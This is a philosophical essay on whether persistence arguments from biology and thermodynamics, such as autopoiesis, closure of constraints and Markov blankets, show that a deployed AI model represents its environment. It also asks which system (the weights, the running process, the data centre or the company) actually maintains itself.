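# Which system maintains itself when an AI model depends on data centres and companies

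## The argument from persistence to modelling, and the parts of a deployed AI model

A persistence argument starts from the fact that a system keeps itself in existence and concludes that the system carries a model of its surroundings. Biologists, neuroscientists and physicists have built several such arguments, mostly with living things in mind. The usual example is a cell, which takes in nutrients, uses their energy to rebuild its membrane and proteins, and gives off heat. Once this work stops, the cell decays. By contrast, an AI model of the kind behind a chatbot is a very large set of numbers on a storage device, and the numbers stay the same even if nobody runs the model for a year. To run, the model needs chips, electricity and cooling, which a company provides and pays for. It is therefore unclear whether a persistence argument applied to AI is about the model, the model with its machines,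 the company, or something larger still.

Researchers can also look for representations in a neural network by examining its internal workings, and their findings do not depend on any persistence argument. This section is only about what the persistence arguments prove.

### The argument in four premises

Let S stand for the system in question. With every step written out, the argument runs as follows.

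1. S keeps itself in existence by dissipating energy, that is, by turning usable energy into heat.
2. Whatever keeps itself in existence in this way, in a changing environment, must carry information about that environment.
3. That information amounts to a model of the environment.
4. The model sits in component C of S. In the case of AI, C is the network's learned representations: patterns that the network acquired in training, that correspond to something outside it, and that play a part in its computation.

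Premise 1 is a factual claim about a particular S. The theories behind these arguments usually take it as given. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026), an engineering guide to one of these theories, says the theory starts from the observation that many natural systems consume energy to organise themselves and so maintain their structure. But consuming energy is not enough to make the premise true. *On the thermodynamics of prediction under dissipative adaptation* (2020) counts flames, convection cells, mechanical cracks and lightning strikes among the structures that form by dissipating energy, and a lightning strike does very little to maintain itself. S must use some of the energy, through its own activity, to maintain itself.

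Four families of argument support premise 2, premise 3 or both. Autopoietic arguments start from a system that produces its own components and boundary. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) gives the example of a bacterium, whose self-production determines which chemicals around it are food and which are poison. Free-energy arguments start from anything that has a statistical boundary. *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (Friston, 2019) concludes that one can interpret the internal states of such a thing as making inferences about what lies outside it. Information-thermodynamic arguments start from the energy needed to keep records. *The thermodynamics of prediction* (Still, Sivak and colleagues, 2012) shows that a system with a memory of its surroundings must be predictive to waste as little energy as possible. Good-regulator arguments start from control.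 *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) claims that the simplest fully successful regulator must share the structure of what it regulates. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result, with a different notion of model, that also covers an organism regulating its own body.

The word "model" has a weak meaning in most of this literature. *Theory of nonequilibrium free energy transduction by molecular machines* (2019) attributes a model of the environment even to a single molecule, provided that the molecule is thermodynamically efficient, and adds that the model may be only implicit. Virgo and colleagues allow that the model may be trivial. According to *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (2021), the central lemma of that theory covers self-organising systems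 of any type and scale that have the right kind of boundary, and Still and colleagues also claim their result for all scales. This generality is attractive to a physicist, but it means that anyone applying the argument to AI cannot use the theory to identify S.

Premise 4, the localisation step, makes a further inference. It goes from the claim that the whole system models its surroundings to the claim that a particular part of the system holds the model. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, use the example of a bird that hides food in a forest and later finds it again. The bird's survival shows that it carries information about the forest. Showing that the information is in its brain and not in its feathers takes a different kind of evidence, which zoologists have.

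### The terms from thermodynamics and information theory

Entropy measures uncertainty about the state of a system. If the possible states have probabilities p, the entropy in bits is the sum of −p log₂ p over all of them. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a system with four equally likely states has 2. A living thing has low entropy in the sense that its atoms stay within a tiny fraction of their possible arrangements. Kolchinsky and Wolpert cite an estimate that, for every arrangement of an *E. coli* bacterium's atoms that makes up a living cell, there are on the order of 2^46,000,000 possible arrangements. Random drift would almost never keep the atoms in a living arrangement.

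Equilibrium is the state a system settles into when nothing drives it. There is no net flow of energy or matter through the system, and no more work can be extracted from it. Cells stay far from equilibrium by burning fuel. Still and colleagues report that, in the cell's molecular motors, one molecule of ATP, the cell's common fuel, releases about 0.5 electronvolts, roughly twenty times the energy of thermal motion at room temperature.

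Most of this energy ends up as heat, a loss of usable energy called dissipation. By Landauer's principle, a process that lowers the entropy of a system by n bits must release at least n × k<sub>B</sub>T ln 2 of heat, where T is the temperature and k<sub>B</sub> is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (Djordjevic, 2026) puts this minimum at about 2.87 × 10<sup>-21</sup> joules per bit at 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature.

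Low entropy alone does not show that any such work is going on. As Kolchinsky and Wolpert point out, a rock also stays in a low-entropy state for a long time, because everything in it happens very slowly. A drive in a drawer keeps its pattern of ones and zeros for much the same reason. A cell and a stored model can both last a year, but the cell lasts because it is constantly repaired, while the file lasts because nothing disturbs it. Premise 1 concerns only persistence through repair.

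Mutual information measures how much the state of one thing tells about the state of another. For a system X and an environment Y it is the sum, over all pairs of states, of

p(x, y) × log₂ [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ].

Kolchinsky and Wolpert use the example of an animal whose food is equally likely to be on the left or the right. If the animal has a two-position internal switch that always matches the food's location, only two combinations occur, left with left and right with right, each with probability 1/2. If the switch and food were independent, each of these would have probability 1/4. The ratio is therefore 2, its logarithm is 1, and the sum is exactly 1 bit. If the switch instead records something irrelevant, such as whether it rained, all four combinations have probability 1/4, every ratio is 1, every logarithm is 0, and the animal has no information about its food. Djordjevic uses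 a similar pair of cases to show that two memories of the same size, with the same minimum energy requirement, can differ by a whole bit in the information they carry about what matters. In the food example, a switch that is right three times in four carries only about 0.19 bits.

The same example shows how an argument gets from energy to prediction. Still and colleagues compare two quantities: the memory I<sub>mem</sub>, which is the information that a system's present state carries about the present signal from outside, and the predictive information I<sub>pred</sub>, which is what the same state carries about the next signal. They prove that the energy dissipated while the signal changes is, on average,

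W<sub>diss</sub> = k<sub>B</sub>T ln 2 × (I<sub>mem</sub> − I<sub>pred</sub>),

with both quantities in bits. Let the switch record today's food perfectly, so that I<sub>mem</sub> is 1 bit, and let the food stay in place overnight three times in four. The switch then carries 0.19 bits about tomorrow. The other 0.81 bits are what the paper calls nostalgia, and at 300 kelvin they cost about 2.3 zeptojoules. If the food never moved, the cost would fall to zero; if it moved at random every night, the animal would pay for the full bit.

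This is a theorem, but it supports a weaker claim than premises 2 and 3 together. A system with no memory satisfies the equation with zero on both sides, so efficiency alone does not require memory. Still and colleagues instead justify including memory by observing that many biological functions need some correspondence between organism and environment. They also assume that the system does not act back on the signal, but an animal does so when it eats the food, and a company does so when it changes its market. The equation also holds for wasteful systems, but it implies that a system with memory must be predictive only if that system has to approach the greatest possible efficiency, and many things persist while wasting a lot of energy.

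### What a deployed model consists of

When people speak of an AI model in use, they may mean any of several things.

The central part of a deployed model is its weights, the stored numbers that determine what the neural network computes. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion of them. Training adjusts the weights little by little until the network's predictions are good enough, which took about 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations for GPT-3. Barandiaran and Almendros explain that the weights then stay fixed until someone trains the network again. Anyone who has the file of weights can copy it, and the copies work equally well.

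A running process is a computation that uses the weights. The operator loads the weights into the memory of a set of chips, and the process predicts the next word or part of a word in a text, adds it to the text and repeats. For each prediction it computes activations, which are intermediate numbers that depend on the text and that it later discards. Many processes can run from the same weights at once, and ending one does not change the weights.

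The conversation is the text that the process has received and produced so far. In a plain language model, only this text links one step to the next. Barandiaran and Almendros compare the model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on notes and photographs. Developers of AI agents, in which a model carries out tasks with some independence, add other stores of notes outside the network.

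The serving infrastructure includes the chips, memory, power supply, cooling and software that run a model for its users. It uses nearly all the electricity. The machines are not specific to the model, because the same chips can run a competitor's model or a weather forecast.

The developer is the organisation that trains the model and usually decides where it runs, what it costs and when to withdraw it. It depends on suppliers, including chip makers, electricity companies and the people who sort and label training data. Barandiaran and Almendros count this labour, along with the energy and raw materials, as part of what a language model is. They also run into the difficulty about S. They write that it is "difficult to tell" what the system in GPT is, since there is the input, the set of mathematical operations that transforms it, and the underlying hardware, which works in the same way whatever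 it is processing.

Regulators have a related difficulty, because laws such as the EU's AI Act place different duties on those who provide a model and those who provide a system. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, searched the academic literature and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents for definitions of both terms, found them inconsistent, and proposed their own. For today's neural networks, they define an AI model as the trained parameters (weights) and the architecture, which specifies exactly how the parameters turn inputs into outputs. They define an AI system as one or more models, an interface for inputs and outputs, and the configuration that connects these and any other components. The model also includes any adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that a developer trains later and attaches. A database that the model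 consults while running is part of the system but not the model, and the user's prompt is part of neither.

These definitions are useful for naming the parts, but they have two limits here. First, the regulators' "AI system" is not the S of the persistence argument. Sun and colleagues draw their line so that duties fall on whoever controls a component, and say that lawmakers should revise or drop the line if it stops serving that purpose. Second, their definition of a system does not list chips or power among its essential parts, which is a large omission for an argument about energy. They notice a similar gap in the influential 2019 framework of the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, which describes an AI system as sensors, actuators and a logic connecting them, and leaves out the computer that runs the logic.

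The word "model" also calls for caution. In premise 3 it means a representation of something, but in "AI model" it has largely lost that meaning. Sun and colleagues show the change in successive OECD documents, which in 2022 treated a model as a representation of a system's environment and by 2024 treated it chiefly as a component that makes inferences. They call current language models "not obviously models of anything in the traditional sense", though they grant that GPT-3, before its developers tuned it for use, was a model of the text it had learned from. The name "AI model" therefore does not establish premise 4. Learned representations also fall only partly within the model under the new definitions, because training fixes them in the model's weights but they take effect in the activations, which are not part of the model.

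### The candidates for S

The parts of a deployment combine into six candidates for S. Each wider candidate includes more of the activity that might satisfy premise 1, and more places outside the network where the information might be.

| Candidate for S | What it contains | Where else in S the information could be |
|---|---|---|
| The stored model | Weights and architecture | Nowhere outside the network |
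| The running model | The same, with activations and the current conversation | The text of the conversation |
| The model with its serving infrastructure | The same, with chips, power supply, cooling and operating software | Temperature controls, software that forecasts demand |
| The developer | The same, with staff, records, money and other models | The staff's knowledge, the accounts, market research |
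| The developer with its suppliers | The same, with chip makers, electricity companies and data workers | Any of the other firms |
| An AI agent that must pay its own running costs | A model with tools, a store of notes and a budget | The notes, the record of payments |

Premises 2 and 3 are general statements whose truth does not depend on the candidate, but the truth of premises 1 and 4 does. A candidate must first satisfy premise 1, because premise 2 applies only to systems that keep themselves in existence. It must then satisfy premise 4. If it does not, S as a whole may still model its surroundings, but that would not be evidence of what the network has learned.

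## What it takes for a system to maintain itself

Many things fall between a rock and a living cell, so the table separates five grades of persistence. Systems further down the table do more to maintain themselves.

| Grade | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Passive stability | The thing lasts because little happens to it | A rock |
| Structure driven from outside | Energy flowing through a material creates a pattern, and outside conditions keep the energy flowing | A Bénard cell, a small column of circulating liquid in a heated pan |
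| Partial self-support | A process produces some of the conditions it needs to continue | A candle flame |
| Closure of constraints | The structures that channel energy in the system each depend on, and help maintain, others in the same system | The organs of an animal; perhaps an ecosystem |
| Autopoiesis | The system's processes produce its own components and its own boundary | A cell |

Most artefacts, like a rock, can persist without any activity. An organism, as Bich (2024) notes in *Biological Organization*, can almost never shut its processes down. Montévil and Mossio (2015) observe in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints* that a computer's components do not disintegrate when someone dismantles it. A heart, by contrast, soon decays outside a body.

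Bénard cells form when a stove heats a thin layer of oil strongly enough from below. Warm oil rises, cooler oil sinks, and the flow settles into a regular pattern that vanishes soon after the stove is turned off. The pattern uses energy, but it does nothing to keep the stove burning or the pan in place. Bich makes a similar point about hurricanes and whirlwinds, which arise when outside conditions are right and are shaped mostly by those conditions.

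A candle flame helps keep itself burning. Its heat melts the wax, which climbs the wick, turns to vapour and burns, and the rising hot gas draws in fresh air. But the flame makes neither the wick nor the wax, and it uses up both. According to *What makes biological organisation teleological?* (Mossio and Bich, 2017), it is controversial whether self-organising dissipative systems, such as flames, have even a simple form of self-determination.

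### Closure of constraints

Montévil and Mossio distinguish processes, in which matter and energy change, from constraints, which steer those changes. Suppose that a process turns A into B over a certain timescale. A structure C is a constraint on that process if it meets two conditions:

1. C makes a difference to how A turns into B.
2. The features of C that make this difference stay the same over that timescale.

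Bich's example is a pipe that carries water from a pond, across hills and a valley, to a tank. The water would not reach the tank without the pipe, and the flow does not change the pipe.

An enzyme is a constraint on a chemical reaction. Lactase speeds up the splitting of lactose, the sugar in milk, by giving the reaction an easier path, but it supplies none of the energy or matter. It meets condition 1 because reactions of this kind can be so slow without an enzyme that they would take centuries. It meets condition 2 because, although it changes while bound to the sugar, it returns to its original form when they separate. The enzyme decays over a much longer period, but it is the same at the end of the reaction as at the start.

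A cell membrane is a constraint on the movement of molecules. It keeps the cell's sugars, salts and amino acids from drifting away, and its pumps and channels control what enters and leaves. The membrane keeps its structure while a sugar molecule crosses, and a pump that changes shape to move the molecule changes back afterwards. Over a longer period, the membrane's fatty molecules and pumps deteriorate, and the cell replaces them.

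Because constraints wear out, something has to rebuild them. One constraint depends on another if the second steers a process that produces or repairs the features that let the first act as a constraint. Lactase, for example, depends on ribosomes, which assemble the cell's proteins, and on messenger RNA, the copy of a gene that ribosomes work from. Making the enzyme uses up neither of them, so both count as constraints on its production. A dependence is direct if no further process is needed before the relevant feature exists.

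A set of constraints has closure, on Montévil and Mossio's definition, if

1. each constraint in the set depends directly on at least one other in the set;
2. each constraint in the set has at least one other in the set that depends on it, directly or indirectly;
3. nobody can divide the set into two sets that each have closure.

In a simplified picture of a cell, certain enzymes steer the reactions that make the membrane's fatty molecules, ribosomes steer the production of those enzymes, and the membrane holds in the concentrated solution in which ribosomes form and work. Each therefore depends on one of the other two and supports the other. In a bacterium that lives on lactose, lactase also belongs to the wider network, because the cell builds its other constraints with energy and carbon from the sugars that lactase releases.

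A process can be circular without having closure. Water evaporates, forms clouds, falls as rain and runs back to the sea, but Montévil and Mossio argue that this cycle lacks closure because clouds and rivers do not act as constraints on one another. The sun and the ground drive and shape the whole cycle from outside. Rubin, Roli and colleagues (2026) complain in *Genealogies of organizational closure* that people often confuse closure with feedback loops, recursive algorithms and self-organisation. A thermostat uses feedback to keep a room warm but makes none of its own parts. Similarly, a program that takes its own output as its next input does not build or repair the chip it runs on.

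### Autopoietic and allopoietic machines

The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced the term "autopoiesis" in the early 1970s, from the Greek words for "self" and "production". They applied it to a network of processes that produces the components that keep the network going. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, describes how a cell does this. Its metabolism produces proteins, nucleic acids and fats. Conditions inside the cell allow these molecules to fold and assemble into working parts. Some of these parts move nutrients, salts and waste across the membrane, which keeps conditions inside the cell right for further folding and assembly.

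Maturana and Varela used the word "machine" for both living and non-living systems. They contrasted autopoietic machines, which produce themselves, with allopoietic machines, which produce something other than themselves. Their example of an allopoietic machine was a car, whose parts work together to produce motion but were made in factories. An autopoietic machine may make other things too. Yeast, for example, gives off alcohol but also makes more yeast.

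Autopoiesis and closure of constraints are closely related. Montévil and Mossio propose closure to correct the older theory, autopoiesis, which in their view did not explain how an organism's circularity differs from any other circular chain of causes. Closure also requires less, because the system does not have to make its own membrane or other physical boundary. According to Mossio and Bich, an ecosystem or a partnership between species might therefore have closure, but they think closure outside biology is highly unlikely. Some social theorists have gone further and called human organisations autopoietic.

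### From self-production to sensitivity

The autopoietic argument for modelling starts from these ideas. It has four premises before anything about models comes in:

1. A system that produces itself is precarious: it will break down unless its own activity continues.
2. Because the system is precarious, some conditions are good for it and others are bad.
3. To survive in a changing environment, it must regulate its exchanges with that environment accordingly.
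4. To regulate them, it must be sensitive to the environment.

Premise 1 is true of every known organism. Proteins fall apart on their own, and heat or acidity can ruin their shape, so a cell has to keep replacing them. Bich mentions bacterial spores as an extreme case, and even they shut down only partially. But self-production alone does not make a system precarious. Cells are precarious because they produce themselves out of materials that do not last. A stainless steel machine that could assemble itself could then stand idle for decades.

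Premise 2 has a weaker and a stronger reading. On the weaker reading, a condition is good for a system if it helps the system continue, and bad if it does the opposite. On the stronger reading, the system in some sense cares about its own existence. The philosopher Thompson (2011) defines living as "sense-making in precarious conditions", where sense-making is roughly the activity through which an organism's surroundings come to matter to it. Others had already interpreted self-maintenance as a kind of self-affirmation, and Barrett questions whether precariousness gives any grounds for that. The argument for modelling does not need the stronger reading, since poison shortens a bacterium's existence whether or not the bacterium cares about anything.

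The weaker reading also applies to a candle flame, which is a problem for premise 3. A flame is precarious, and a draught can put it out. The flame bends in the draught but does nothing to protect itself. Something can therefore be precarious, and help to sustain itself, without regulating its exchanges with the environment.

Self-production does not close this gap. Bich points out that a network of mutually dependent constraints can absorb some disturbances passively. If damage removes some components, for example, the network may return to its earlier state simply because its coupled processes make more of them. For this reason, Ezequiel Di Paolo argued in 2005 that the theory of autopoiesis was incomplete. He added adaptivity, a system's capacity to regulate itself in relation to the limits of what it can survive.

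There is good evidence that real cells need regulation. One of Bich's examples is the bacterium *Synechococcus*, which photosynthesizes and also captures nitrogen from its surroundings. Photosynthesis releases oxygen, which poisons the enzyme that captures nitrogen, so the bacterium cannot do both at once. It photosynthesizes by day and captures nitrogen by night, with an internal clock that switches the relevant genes on and off. A cell could have all the right components and still poison one of its own enzymes if each component worked whenever it had the materials. Premise 3 is therefore well supported as a finding about organisms, but it does not follow from the definition of self-production.

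Premise 4 has a smaller gap. Regulation requires sensitivity to something, but that can be the system's own state. A cell makes its fuel, ATP, faster when it runs low. The ATP level carries some information about the food outside, since less food eventually means less ATP, but it also depends on how fast the cell has been using it. Other kinds of regulation track the surroundings closely. In quorum sensing, bacteria release a signalling molecule and respond to its concentration around them, which rises with the number of bacteria nearby.

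Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, use the same ingredients to say what an agent is. They set three conditions:

- Individuality: the system's own activity marks it off from its environment. A cell does this by making itself, membrane included.
- Interactional asymmetry: the system is a source of its interaction with the environment. A bacterium that swims meets this condition, but one that a current carries along does not do so by drifting.
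- Normativity: the system regulates the interaction in relation to norms, and on the account that Barandiaran and Almendros give of this condition, the norms must be the system's own. A bacterium that turns away from poison is acting on a norm that comes from its need to survive.

They define an agent as an autonomous organisation that adaptively regulates its coupling with the environment and thereby helps to sustain itself. They think even very simple protocells, the forerunners of living cells, can qualify, and they say agency is not restricted to living organisms. Tomczyk takes this up in *I Act Therefore I Live?* and argues that the enactive approach, to which these conditions belong, can show that groups of people and combinations of humans and machines are autonomous agents. Barandiaran and Almendros, however, conclude that a language model is not an autonomous agent.

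The three conditions require regulation, and regulation requires some sensitivity. None of them explicitly requires a model of the environment, and it takes a further argument to show that regulation needs one.

### Whether sensitivity is already a model

Jaeger follows the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen in calling organisms anticipatory systems, which need internal predictive models of the world to survive. He defines such models very broadly, as processes or structures in an organism that work in relation to the projected outcomes of its actions. He says they "need not be representational" and need not involve cognition or intention, and that simple evolved mechanisms are often enough.

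Bacteria show how broad this definition is. Some make the enzymes for digesting lactose mainly when lactose is present, so an observer who finds the enzymes can infer that lactose is probably there too. This means there is mutual information between the cell and its environment. But the cell is only reacting to what is present, and its response doesn't concern the future or anything out of its reach.

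Other bacteria swim towards food, which is Jaeger's own example. *E. coli* swims in a straight line, then tumbles and sets off in a random direction. It compares the current concentration of nutrients with that of a few seconds earlier, and tumbles less often if the concentration is rising. On average, this takes it towards the food. The mechanism includes a short memory, and it works because a recent increase usually means that there is more food ahead. In Jaeger's broad sense, it is predictive. Yet one can explain all of this behaviour in terms of receptors, a delay and a motor, without mentioning a model.

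The circadian clock in *Synechococcus* is a stronger candidate for representation. Like other circadian clocks, it keeps running for days in constant light. Its state can therefore fail to match the time of day outside, and it can prepare the cell for a dawn that does not come. Many philosophers reserve the word "representation" for such internal states, which guide behaviour in the absence of what they represent and can be inaccurate.

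The autopoietic argument covers only the first of these cases. A system that regulates its exchanges with the environment must respond to differences that matter to it, as the lactose-digesting bacterium does. Whether it also has a memory, or an internal state that anticipates events, depends on how that organism solved its particular problems, and biologists have to find out by studying it. The argument therefore gives fair support to the claim that self-regulating systems carry information about their surroundings. It doesn't support the further claim that this information amounts to a model, unless any useful sensitivity counts as a model.

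Varela, Thompson and others developed the autopoietic account into the enactive approach to the mind, which treats cognition as something an organism does in dealing with its surroundings. Enactivists often deny that this requires an inner picture of the world. On their view, a bacterium stays near food by moving, and an internal copy of the nutrient gradient would add nothing. Their disagreement with Jaeger is partly verbal, since he also denies that his models have to be representations. But anyone who uses the autopoietic argument to show that a system contains a detailed representation of the world draws a conclusion that many of the argument's supporters reject.

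### Needing supplies and leaving one's upkeep to others

One could object that nothing maintains itself in the way premise 1 of the persistence argument requires. Plants need sunlight, animals need plants or other animals, people cannot make their own vitamin C, and infants would die without care. On this view, if dependence disqualified a system, no organism would qualify, so there is no reason to exclude a machine merely because someone else powers and repairs it.

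Montévil and Mossio answer the first half of this objection by explicitly distinguishing closure from independence. A system with closure is physically open because it exchanges energy and matter with its environment, and its closure depends on certain outside conditions. Those conditions can include constraints that the system does not maintain. In their abstract illustrative network, three of five constraints form the closed set. One of the other two depends on the set but does not support it, and the other supports the set but does not depend on it. Neither belongs to the system, but the three still count as closed.

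A system can need outside supplies and still do its own upkeep. Supplies are the energy and matter a system uses, and upkeep is the work of building and repairing the structures that use them. A plant needs sunlight, water and carbon dioxide, but its own enzymes make its leaves, whereas a car needs petrol and also a mechanic to replace its brakes. Both stop working if the supply ends, so cutting off the supply does not show whether a system does its own upkeep.

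A better test is to imagine that the outside help continues but the system's own activity stops. If the system would last just as well, its activity is not what maintains it. A plant whose cells have stopped working rots, however much light and water it gets. A painting in a museum has no activity of its own, and it lasts for as long as the staff control the humidity and restore the paint. A car in a collector's garage can stay in good order for decades although nobody drives it.

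The hard case is a hospital patient. Suppose that a woman in intensive care needs a ventilator to breathe, a drip to feed her, a dialysis machine to clear waste from her blood, and nurses to turn her so that she does not get sores. They do much of what her body would normally do for itself, and she would soon die without them. Yet it would be strange to say that she is no longer a self-maintaining system.

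The definition of closure explains why. The ventilator is a constraint on the flow of oxygen because it affects the flow and the flow does not use it up. But her body does nothing to maintain the ventilator, so it is an outside support and not part of her. Her breathing muscles have temporarily stopped contributing to the set. Her heart, blood vessels and liver still contribute, as do the many kinds of tissue that make and repair one another, and together they still meet the three conditions. The set is smaller and needs more outside help, but it is closed.

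She also passes the test of continued help. If her cells stopped working, the ventilator and the drip would keep running, but her body would decay. The machines keep her alive only because her cells use the oxygen and sugar to rebuild themselves. Even stitches work this way, holding the edges of a wound together while her skin grows across it.

Outside care can increase a great deal without turning a self-maintaining system into a maintained object, but the line between the two is not always sharp. A frozen embryo in a fertility clinic persists much as a rock does, because the clinic supplies liquid nitrogen that keeps it so cold that hardly anything happens inside it. After thawing, it can start maintaining itself again. A donated kidney kept on a pump before transplant is harder to classify. Its cells still make their own proteins and membranes, but the kidney no longer receives supplies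 from the donor's body or does anything for that body in return. Whether it maintains itself depends on whether the question is about the cells or the organ.

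## Whether the facts fix where a system ends

As with the donated kidney, whether an AI model maintains itself may depend on where one draws the system's boundary. A mathematical test for that boundary would therefore be useful. The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle includes a mathematical definition of a boundary, the Markov blanket, which several of the theory's supporters have used to say where organisms and minds end.

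### Markov blankets

Let z stand for the variables inside a system, b for a set of variables around them, and s for everything else. The set b is a Markov blanket of z if

p(z, s | b) = p(z | b) × p(s | b).

Someone who knows b learns nothing more about z by finding out about s. "The blanket" usually means the smallest such set. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the idea in 1988 for reasoning about many uncertain quantities at once. It saves work because anyone estimating z can ignore whatever lies beyond b.

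In a causal graph, an arrow from X to Y means that X directly influences Y. The blanket of a set of variables consists of its parents (variables with arrows into it), its children (variables it has arrows into) and the children's other parents. Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues illustrate this with a burglar alarm in *The Emperor’s New Markov Blankets* (2022). A burglar or a cat can cause movement in the house, and either movement or a power surge can set off the alarm. The blanket of "movement" contains the burglar and the cat (its parents), the alarm (its child) and the surge (the alarm's other parent). If the alarm is ringing, learning that there was no surge makes it more likely that something moved.

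The following graph of a deployed AI model is an original illustration, and it is far simpler than any real company. Its variables are past revenue M, the company C, the weights W, the power supply E, the running model R, customers' needs N, prompts P and answers A. There are eight arrows:

M→C, C→W, C→E, W→R, E→R, N→P, P→R, R→A.

Past revenue affects what the company can do. The company trains the weights and buys the power. The running model depends on the weights, the power and the prompt to produce the answer.

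The weights have one parent, C, and one child, R, whose other parents are E and P. The blanket of the weights alone is therefore {C, R, P, E}. Power belongs in it for the same reason as the surge in the alarm example. If the running model fails on an ordinary prompt while the power is on, the file of weights is more likely to be corrupt. The same procedure works for other sets.

| Inside | Blanket | Everything else |
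|---|---|---|
| {W}, the weights | {C, R, P, E} | M, N, A |
| {R}, the running process | {W, E, P, A} | M, C, N |
| {W, E, R}, the model with its power supply | {C, P, A} | M, N |
| {C, W, E, R}, the company with its model and power | {M, P, A} | N |
| {M, A}, past revenue and answers | {C, R} | W, E, N, P |

Past revenue and today's answers together also have a blanket, though nobody would call them a system. There are 254 ways to choose some but not all of the eight variables, and the rule gives a blanket for every choice, though in some cases the blanket includes all the remaining variables. Having a blanket therefore does not narrow the choice between candidates.

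The result also depends on which variables the graph contains. The set with exactly {P, A}, the prompts and answers, as its blanket is {M, C, W, E, R}, which includes the company and its past revenue. An engineer might regard the prompts and answers as the model's whole interface with the world, but {P, A} is the blanket of the model and its power supply only if we treat the company as a fixed background. That is reasonable over an hour, when the company changes little, but not over three years, when it may retrain or withdraw the model.

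### From a blanket to a model

The free-energy argument requires more than a Markov blanket. Da Costa's *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2023) gives one version of the argument.

1. A thing that persists keeps returning to a limited range of states. Mathematically, the thing and its surroundings together have a steady state, in which the probability of each combination of states stays the same over time.
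2. To be distinct from its surroundings, the thing must have a boundary, and this boundary is a Markov blanket.
3. The blanket consists of sensory states, through which the outside affects the inside, and active states, through which the inside affects the outside.
4. Each state of the blanket goes with an average state of the inside and an average state of the outside. If a smooth function leads from the inside average to the outside average, the inside tracks the outside.
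5. One can then treat each internal state as standing for a set of probabilities about the outside, and the changes inside as approximate Bayesian inference, the updating of those probabilities on new evidence.

The theory takes its name from the quantity that such inference reduces. For a sensory state b, the variational free energy is

F = −log₂ p(b) + Σ q log₂ (q / p),

where the sum runs over the possible states of the outside, q is the probability that the inside assigns to each, and p is its correct probability given b. Suppose that it rains half the time, and that a sensor reads "wet" on 80% of rainy days and 20% of dry ones. A wet reading has a probability of 1/2, so the first term is 1 bit, and the correct probability of rain is then 80%. If the internal state stands for 80%, the sum is zero and F is 1 bit. If it stands for 50%, F is about 1.32 bits. Moving from 50% to 80% lowers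 the free energy and also gives a better estimate of the weather.

A blanket does not guarantee step 4. Pearson (2026), in *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?*, stresses that the steady state, the blanket and the smooth function are separate conditions, and that the interpretation as inference follows only if all three hold. While a developer serves a stored model without retraining it, the weights stay the same whatever the prompts are. A function of constant weights can yield only one average state of the outside, but customers' needs vary with the prompts. The weights therefore track nothing during this period, however much they may encode from training. Over several years the weights do vary, because the developer replaces them.

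Even when all the conditions hold, the conclusion is modest. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, distinguish being a model from having one, using the example of the Watt governor, a spinning device that keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. The governor is a model in the sense that an observer can describe it as inferring something about the engine. Some neuroscientists think brains have a model that they use to make inferences, but the governor does not have one. Ramstead, Friston and Hipólito (2020), in *Is the free-energy principle a formal theory of semantics?*, borrow an example from the philosopher William Ramsey. A tan is a response to the sun, but few people would say it represents the sun.

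Step 2 also assumes that someone has already picked out the thing. *Design, Cups, and Blankets* (2026) treats the wall, rim and handle of a cup as its Markov blanket, although a cup does nothing to maintain itself. In robotics, *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* uses the blanket to identify one part of a larger system as the agent, with sensor readings and control signals as the boundary. This works well for a robot because its designer has decided which signals are sensor readings and which are control signals.

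Free-energy theorists writing about language models have mostly stressed how the models differ from organisms. In *Generating meaning* (2024), Giovanni Pezzulo, Friston and others argue that generative AI learns passively from data, whereas an organism learns by acting to stay alive and sensing the effects. This objection applies better to a plain text predictor than to an AI agent that runs commands and reads the results. In *Artificial consciousness* (2024), Wanja Wiese argues that ordinary computers lack a kind of causal flow found in self-organising systems. His argument concerns how the hardware works, so it applies to the model together with its machines, and would apply equally if the machines were running a weather forecast.

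### Boundaries in the world and boundaries on a map

Bruineberg and colleagues make the best-known objection to using blankets in this way. They distinguish "Pearl blankets", which are tools for reasoning within a statistical model, from "Friston blankets", which are supposed to be real boundaries between organisms and their environments. They compare Pearl blankets to the contour lines on a map and Friston blankets to mountains and rivers. They argue that the success of the mathematics does not justify treating a Pearl blanket as a Friston blanket.

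Their main evidence is a simulation that Friston published in 2013. In it, particles move through a fluid and influence one another at short range, but a third of them cannot exert any electrochemical force on the rest. Once the particles had formed a blob, Friston drew up a table of which particles affected which. He used an algorithm to find the eight most densely connected particles and declared these the inside. The rule about parents and children then gave a blanket of particles around them, which looks much like a cell membrane.

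Friston chose the inside first, and that choice determined the blanket. Bruineberg and colleagues add that his table included electrochemical influences but left out the Newtonian forces in the same simulation, and that a different threshold for counting two particles as connected would have given a different table. The boundary in the eight-arrow graph also depends on the starting choice, surrounding the weights if we start with {W} or the company if we start there.

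Ramstead (2021), in *The empire strikes back*, replies that both kinds are Markov blankets in different mathematical settings, just as 1 is the same number among the whole numbers and among the real numbers. He also denies that the theory must claim its boundaries exist in nature. On his account, scientists use blankets to model boundaries and then test those models against data. This is a reasonable defence of the theory as a scientific method, but it doesn't supply the S that the persistence argument needs, because the scientist has to propose the boundary and may propose one around the data centre to predict electricity use and another around the company to predict its prices.

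Seth and colleagues see a continuum between the two kinds of blanket. A scientist can start with a purely statistical boundary and make the model more realistic, for example by adding the processes through which a cell produces itself. There is then more reason to think the boundary is real, but that reason comes from the added biology. Choosing among the AI candidates would therefore require finding out which of them has such processes.

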